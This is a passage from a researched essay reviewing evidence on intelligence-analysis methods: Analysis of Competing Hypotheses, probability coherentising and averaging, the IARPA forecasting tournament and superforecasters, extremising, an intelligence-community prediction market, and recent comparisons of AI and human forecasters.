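Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which mock analysts judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their answers became less coherent, and they were not significantly more accurate than a control group. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. Among 191 law students judging a suspect's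 guilt, those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect.

The bias that ACH is meant to correct may be rarer among analysts than Heuer supposed. Of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets who judged short cases, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides. Another 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH requires. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence did.

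Much of this evidence, including the Dutch figures, comes from Dhami, Mandel, Mellers, Tetlock and their collaborators, who were already sceptical of ACH. Mandel worked on three of the six experiments that compared ACH users with a control group. Separate teams ran the other three and found a benefit only for the novices in Lehner's experiment. The critics' expectations are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results.

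### The case for structured techniques

In the 2010 reply that appealed to common sense, Heuer also doubted that anyone could run a good experiment on ACH. If a test didn't copy exactly how analysts use the technique, Heuer wrote, "I would be inclined to ignore it".

This objection has some merit, because the tribes task came with a complete list of hypotheses and all the relevant evidence, whereas much of ACH's appeal is that it makes people think of explanations they would have missed and leaves a record that colleagues can check. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* replies that there is no apparent reason why ACH should help with ill-defined problems if it fails on a well-defined one. That isn't fully convincing, because a checklist might help most when there is too much evidence to keep in mind. But Heuer's condition would exempt ACH from almost any test, and only the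 agencies could test it on real cases.

Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that tests should measure the quality of an analysis instead of its accuracy. IARPA-funded researchers later ran such a test, comparing people reasoning unaided, people following a fixed sequence of steps somewhat like ACH, and people using TRACE, a flexible tool the researchers had designed themselves. TRACE users produced the best reasoning, so the fixed sequence may be part of the problem, although well-argued conclusions can still be wrong.

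ACH has had some favourable results. In a 2000 paper, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Stephen Coulthart reviewed research on 12 structured techniques in a dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. In a 2017 article, Coulthart again judged the evidence for ACH highly credible.

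Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami dispute this verdict because the early studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy. Five of the six controlled experiments appeared after Coulthart's article. Coulthart also found that weighting the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for contradictions, which counts against ACH as Heuer designed it.

The case against ACH doesn't extend to every structured technique, because the support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy has held up better. Coulthart found that working face to face makes people less creative, which suggests that analysts should write down their ideas separately before they meet. Of 80 analysts whom Coulthart surveyed at one US agency, a third said they never used structured techniques.

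Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, urged agencies to evaluate the techniques through regular reviews of finished reports and controlled experiments. In a pilot review for RAND, a US research institute, they found that the minority of reports using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. This breadth is useful because policymakers can't prepare for a possibility that nobody mentions. But analysts who choose to use the techniques may be more thorough anyway, and covering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a report more accurate.

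### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also tried improving the 50 analysts' answers by arithmetic alone. They began by coherentising them, which means replacing a set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability with the nearest set that obeys them. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The nearest valid set takes 0.05 off each, giving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance between the two sets, √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, also measures how incoherent the analyst was.

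Coherentising cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. The ACH users gained more because their totals had been further off, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. Averaging the coherentised answers of all 50 analysts then cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original level. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

Some simple benchmarks put these gains in proportion. The errors for equal probabilities and for population shares follow directly from the correct answers.

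| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Individual analysts | 0.23 |
| Random numbers, coherentised | 0.21 |
| Individual analysts, coherentised | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| All 50 analysts, coherentised and averaged | 0.09 |

Guessing 25% for every tribe would have been more accurate than the typical analyst's judgments, even after coherentising, which adjusts estimates to follow the rules of probability. The population shares given on the question sheet were nearly as accurate as the combined judgments of all 50 analysts.

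Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by about as much as it reduced the error of the analysts' answers. Random answers average out at around 25% for each tribe, which is never very far from the truth, so a lower error doesn't prove that the group pooled any knowledge. The rankings are better evidence that it did, because averaging more analysts' answers brought the tribes closer to their correct order, while averaging random answers didn't.

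The researchers had expected a further gain from giving more weight to analysts whose answers were more coherent, but this did slightly worse than a plain average. Under this weighting, someone who gave all four tribes 50% would count only 8% as much as someone whose answers added up properly. The weighting had worked in earlier research with general knowledge questions, perhaps because the people who gave coherent answers also knew more facts, whereas the tribes task gave everyone all the facts on the page.

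These results come from judgments about one fictional prisoner, compared with a "truth" that the researchers calculated, so they can't show which correction would work best on real forecasts. In this task, dividing each probability by the total would have reduced the error to 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the more elaborate method. Coherentising also requires a number for every alternative, so an agency can't apply it to a report that calls one outcome "likely" and omits the rest.

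## What did forecasting tournaments show, and do the same methods work for AI forecasters?

Everyone in the tribes experiment had the same facts, so averaging the analysts' answers could only cancel out their mistakes. People forecasting real events know different things, so combining their forecasts can also pool their knowledge. IARPA paid for a large test of how to do this.

The test was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Each team combined its volunteers' answers and sent the results to an independent evaluator every day. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams also competed against a benchmark, the unweighted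 average of a group of forecasters' answers.

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) won IARPA's forecasting tournament so clearly that the agency stopped funding the other four teams after two years (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*). Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that GJP's best methods did 60% better than a simple average of untrained people working alone, and 40% better than the other teams.

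### Training, teams and superforecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes randomised experiments that the GJP ran inside the tournament. In the first year, some forecasters got 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others learned to imagine more possible futures, and a third group got no training. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions in online teams.

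Probability training worked better than scenario training, so the researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. They also put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, called superforecasters, in five teams of twelve.

The table gives average second-year Brier scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts. It uses the 0-to-2 version of the score, on which always answering 50% gets 0.5.

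| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In a question's first week, untrained people working alone were only slightly better than a coin toss. Teamwork helped them more than training did. In the middle weeks, joining a team lowered an untrained person's score by 18% (lower is better), while training lowered a lone forecaster's by 8%. The effect of training was also less consistent. When the researchers analyzed each period separately, the effect in the second year was statistically significant only in the middle weeks. But the training took only 45 minutes, and its benefit lasted for months.

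The superforecasters' lead is much larger but harder to interpret, because they were not randomly assigned. They had better records, better teammates and the title of superforecaster. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. If their first-year results had been luck, their scores should have fallen in the second year. Their scores didn't fall, but the move to elite teams could have hidden some decline. Better evidence of skill comes from the whole pool of forecasters, whose accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

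Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people to see what good forecasters had in common. Accuracy correlated with reasoning ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent on a question and frequent updating. An agency could test for the first three when hiring, but it would have to watch people forecast to measure the other two.

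Even good methods fail on some questions. One question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

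*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, challenges the experiments themselves. It uses a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying ability from their choices, and finds that the effects of teamwork and training on this ability shrank, largely vanished or reversed after controlling for other variables. Mellers and colleagues had already allowed for differences in the difficulty of the questions people chose, and the effects they found remained after controlling for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Both results can be right, because teamwork might improve forecasts by changing how people approach the task without increasing their ability. An agency would benefit from that too, but it would be wrong to conclude that its analysts had acquired a skill they would keep when working alone.

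### Weighting and extremising

The GJP's largest single gain came from the statistical methods it applied to forecasts after collecting them. Tetlock and colleagues credit these methods with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging, compared with about 10% each for recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together, but they support what Dhami and colleagues call interventions on data.

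The winning algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 50%. Their plain average is 65%, but if the first has a better record and gets three times the weight, the weighted average is 72.5%.

The algorithm then extremised the result, moving it away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%. A common formula for extremising a probability p is:

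extremised forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a = 1, forecasts don't change, and larger values of a move them further from 50%. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A forecast of 30% becomes about 16%, and 50% doesn't change. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9.

Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random errors pull an average forecast towards the middle because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 98%, a forecaster can be too high by at most two points but too low by dozens. Making the average more extreme helps correct for this.

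The other reason is that forecasters have different information. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and three people each find an independent clue that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three clues would multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3), and get about 93%. Extremising the average with a = 3 gives the same answer. If all three had instead found the same clue in the same newspaper article, 70% would be right, and any extremising would make the forecast worse. The best value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

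The reason for extremising was different in the Canadian study, where individual analysts were underconfident. GJP forecasters were overconfident, though by only about 3%, according to Moore and colleagues. Their average forecast could still be too moderate, because each forecaster was using only part of what the group knew.

Extremising can also push a forecast the wrong way. If a kind of coup happens in 5% of comparable cases, a group with evidence that this case is unusually dangerous might give an average forecast of 20%. The formula with a = 2 would cut that to 6%, discarding nearly all of the group's evidence. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving forecasts away from the base rate instead of from 50%. On several public datasets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

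One expert told AI Impacts that later data suggested extremising's success in the tournament was a fluke. Extremising also added little to the superforecasters' accuracy, perhaps because people who share everything they find have less separate information left to combine. An agency would have to estimate the extremising parameter, a, from its own scored forecasts and check it on new ones.

### Did outsiders beat analysts with secret information?

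In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. This became the most famous claim about superforecasters, but the published evidence doesn't support it in that form.

The analysts' forecasts in the main study came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which opened on a classified network in 2010. Participants used points to trade contracts that paid one point if an event happened, so a contract trading at 0.6 points implied a 60% chance of the event. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market.

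IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with the GJP on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 and found the GJP's best method 34.7% more accurate. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, acknowledge that this method used forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column must have relied on partial results or on something else.

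The comparison also changed both the forecasters and the way their forecasts were combined. The GJP method weighted forecasters by their track records and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, while the ICPM used market prices. Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb note in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the ICPM, and that a plain average of GJP forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's team had picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it.

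Much of the 34.7% difference is therefore probably due to the algorithm, which might have helped the analysts just as much. The results are still awkward for the agencies, because volunteers using public sources roughly matched cleared professionals when both groups traded in markets. However, the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialities, since anyone on the ICPM could choose any question.

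### The market against the reports

A market of analysts could still be more accurate than the reports analysts normally write. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the ICPM. Five experienced analysts then inferred probabilities from the reports' wording, as readers had done in Lehner's 2012 study. These inferred probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.416 on average, while the market's probabilities differed by 0.302.

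The market had fresher information, since its questions usually opened at least a month after the report came out. If that explained the market's lead, the lead should have been largest where the delay was longest, but it was smallest there. When readers adjusted a report's forecast for recent events, the forecast's error fell only to 0.394.

The readers had also given their own forecasts before opening each report. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) used these forecasts to reanalyse the data.

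| Forecast | Average Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Probabilities readers inferred from the reports | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Individual analysts had matched the market. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between what readers believed and what they thought the reports implied, and suspected that they were partly reading their own opinions into the text. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary*, replied that two sensible forecasts of the same event will resemble each other even without such bias. The average correlation between one reader's beliefs and another reader's interpretations was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They estimated that the bias accounted for about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

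Lehner and Stastny make the stronger argument about bias, but the case for the market still fails because the comparison can't separate what the reports' writers believed from how readers interpreted their words. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the probabilities readers inferred differed by at least 50 percentage points. For a fair test, an agency would ask the writers for numerical probabilities before posting the questions.

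In 37 cases, people who read a report moved their own forecasts in the opposite direction to the one they thought it implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecasts more accurate. These readers seem to have found the report's explanation of what was driving events more useful than its prediction.

The prediction market had little influence. One of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it, and its funding ended in 2020. None of the 25 interviewees knew of an attempt to use forecasts from ACE-style polls in reports, although agencies did circulate the GJP's training. When asked how such projects could last, 60% of interviewees raised bureaucratic incentives, 56% raised a lack of interest in probabilities, and only 8% mentioned difficulty of use. The interviewees came largely from the researchers' contacts, but their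 answers suggest that greater accuracy alone would not have kept the market running.

### Forecasts by AI

Language models make some of these obstacles easier to overcome, because a model can give numerical forecasts for hundreds of questions and update them daily. Researchers have tried several of the tournament's methods on these models. Tetlock and Mellers took part in some of this work, but the methods predate the 2015 article and are not unique to it, so their reuse is not evidence that the article was influential.

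Pooling forecasts had early success with language models. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though with 31 questions only a large difference would have been detectable. The models also leaned towards "yes", and averaging cannot remove a bias they share.

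Shared errors are also a reason to be cautious about extremising. Models trained on much the same text are like the three people who read the same article, so treating their agreement as independent evidence would make the combined forecast overconfident.

Advice for human forecasters has transferred less well. Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models, then tested more elaborate prompts and added two reasoning models. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, which fits the GJP's finding that people's forecasts scored best when they said they had used their training on comparison classes. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made them less accurate. These models are now old, and the study tested the wording of instructions, so it doesn't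 rule out gains from better search tools or further training.

Testing a model on past events is risky because it may have seen the answers in training. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* to avoid this by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. In their first results, superforecasters clearly beat the best model.

That lead has since nearly disappeared on another set of tests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on the scale used by Metaculus, the forecasting platform that ran the comparison. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in September's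 Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before.

AI forecasters have therefore caught up with very good human ones on public questions of this kind. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from pooling and how much from better models, and the bots had no classified information to weigh.

### Forecasts about AI

Predicting the progress of AI is a separate problem, and superforecasters have done badly at it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's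 count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

AI Impacts had warned that the GJP's findings might not extend to technological progress, because the project's questions were mostly about geopolitics and covered at most the next few years. Arb's 2022 review suggested, with 40% confidence, that expertise could matter more in machine learning than in politics. Starting from how often similar things have happened works well for coups and elections, which have many past cases, but it leads to forecasts that are too low when a technology is improving faster than earlier ones did.

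Todd's results are weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because revenue and test scores both depend on how fast AI improves. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would be wrong on many questions at once. The company leaders' success may also be partly luck, since people selling a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and their forecasts would have been the least accurate if progress had stalled.

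Even so, the results are a problem for weighting forecasters by track record. Over this period, an agency that gave its best election forecasters extra weight on questions about AI would have produced a worse combined forecast than if it had listened to the specialists. It would need separate records for different subjects, and on a new subject it would have few scored forecasts to base them on.
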